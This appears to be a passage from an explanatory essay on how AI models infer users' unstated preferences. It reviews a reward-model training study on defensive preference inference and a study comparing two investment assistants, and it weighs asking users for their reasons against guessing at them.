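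Some researchers think models infer too little. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to keep their family updated but doesn't feel comfortable sharing their real-time location. A model might suggest a service that automatically shares their location whenever they arrive somewhere. This avoids literal real-time sharing, but it builds up a log of the person's movements, which they may dislike even more.

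Taking a user's words literally also means assuming that they are happy with whatever they didn't rule out. A model that attributed to users only what they said would serve them badly if they had left their most important concerns unstated.

Li and colleagues therefore built a dataset of 3,000 preferences, each paired with a vague request. A language model playing several experts wrote chains of reasoning about what the user wanted, and another model criticised and scored each step. The scores depended on how well the step fitted the user's preferences and how well it avoided risks. The researchers then trained a reward model to give similar criticisms and scores, and used it to train a small Qwen model. For each request, the Qwen model wrote five responses, and training made a step more or less likely according to its "advantage":

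advantage = (score for the step − average score) ÷ standard deviation

The full formula adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose four responses take the remark about location literally and score 4 each, while a fifth infers that the user values "autonomy and narrative control", a phrase from the paper, and scores 9. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Each literal response gets an advantage of −0.5 and the fifth gets +2, so training makes the fifth response's inference more likely.

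These scores are invented, but they show where the pressure comes from. The model is rewarded if the reward model scores the inference highly, and no user is present to disagree. The evaluator could compare each step with the written preference. But when the response went beyond that preference, as in the move from privacy to "narrative control", the evaluator had to rely on its own assumptions about what such a person wants. Those assumptions could be wrong, since someone may refuse to share their real-time location because it drains the phone's battery.

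On 300 test cases from the same dataset, the trained model scored 84.7% on the researchers' main accuracy measure, compared with 23.0% for the same model without training or examples. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples, reached 83.3%, so the more elaborate method added little. A rival method did slightly better on a separate error measure, at 30.7% compared with the trained model's 32.3%.

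People also rated how well the models' replies suited users over ten turns of conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method averaged 3.92, just ahead of the best alternative at 3.86. Its score rose from 2.0 at the first turn to 4.6 at the seventh. All five methods improved by between 1.4 and 2.6 points over the same turns, much more than the difference between most of them. This is most likely because the models had more information about the user by then, so hearing more from a user seems to have helped more than training the models to guess better.

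The two aims of this training are not equally risky. A model can notice that a location log is a privacy risk by knowing about location services, without knowing the user's character. It can say, "This would keep a record of everywhere you go. Would that bother you?" That reply protects a user who values privacy without assuming that a user with a weak battery does too. A developer could keep this benefit by rewarding models for mentioning relevant risks, but rewarding them for attributing a value to the user only when the user has confirmed it.

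### Asking for the user's reasons first

Another approach is to have users explain their reasoning before the model replies. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with investment decisions. Twenty-one participants managed a portfolio on a simulated trading platform, choosing among 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old who planned to invest for about ten years. They used two assistants. RecommendAI suggested funds to suit the current portfolio. ExtendAI asked participants to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then returned their text with its comments added in bold.

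ExtendAI fit better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions, while RecommendAI offered more new ideas and took less effort. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred, and their preferences depended partly on their expertise and how they liked to make decisions.

The researchers compared participants' decisions and experiences but didn't count how often the assistants misread them. Participants were also reasoning for an imaginary investor, so the study can't show whether ExtendAI would attribute fewer wrong values to users. But ExtendAI had to infer less about participants' reasons because they had written them down. Röttger and colleagues' results support this indirectly, since AI assistance distorted readers' impressions less when the model had the writer's own paragraph.

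The bold type is useful in itself because a participant could see at a glance which thoughts were theirs and which the model had added. If a model returned the commenter's letter in this form, she could hardly mistake a rule about animals' instincts for something she had written.

Written reasons don't remove every gap, because each reason has unstated premises of its own. If a participant buys a clean energy fund because demand for clean energy is growing, they are assuming that the fund's price doesn't already reflect that growth. But the remaining gaps may matter less. If the commenter writes that the law should protect cats that have to fight for themselves outdoors, her comment still leaves out what she thinks about indoor cats, but it removes any reason for the model to tell her that she opposes neutering.

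Explaining also takes time. In an earlier trial, ten people with some investing experience took a median of about eight minutes to choose a portfolio and write their reasons. That is reasonable for an investment, or for a letter that the commenter will sign. But few people would spend that long explaining themselves to find out whether two sentences about a cat make sense, so a conditional reply is probably better in that case.
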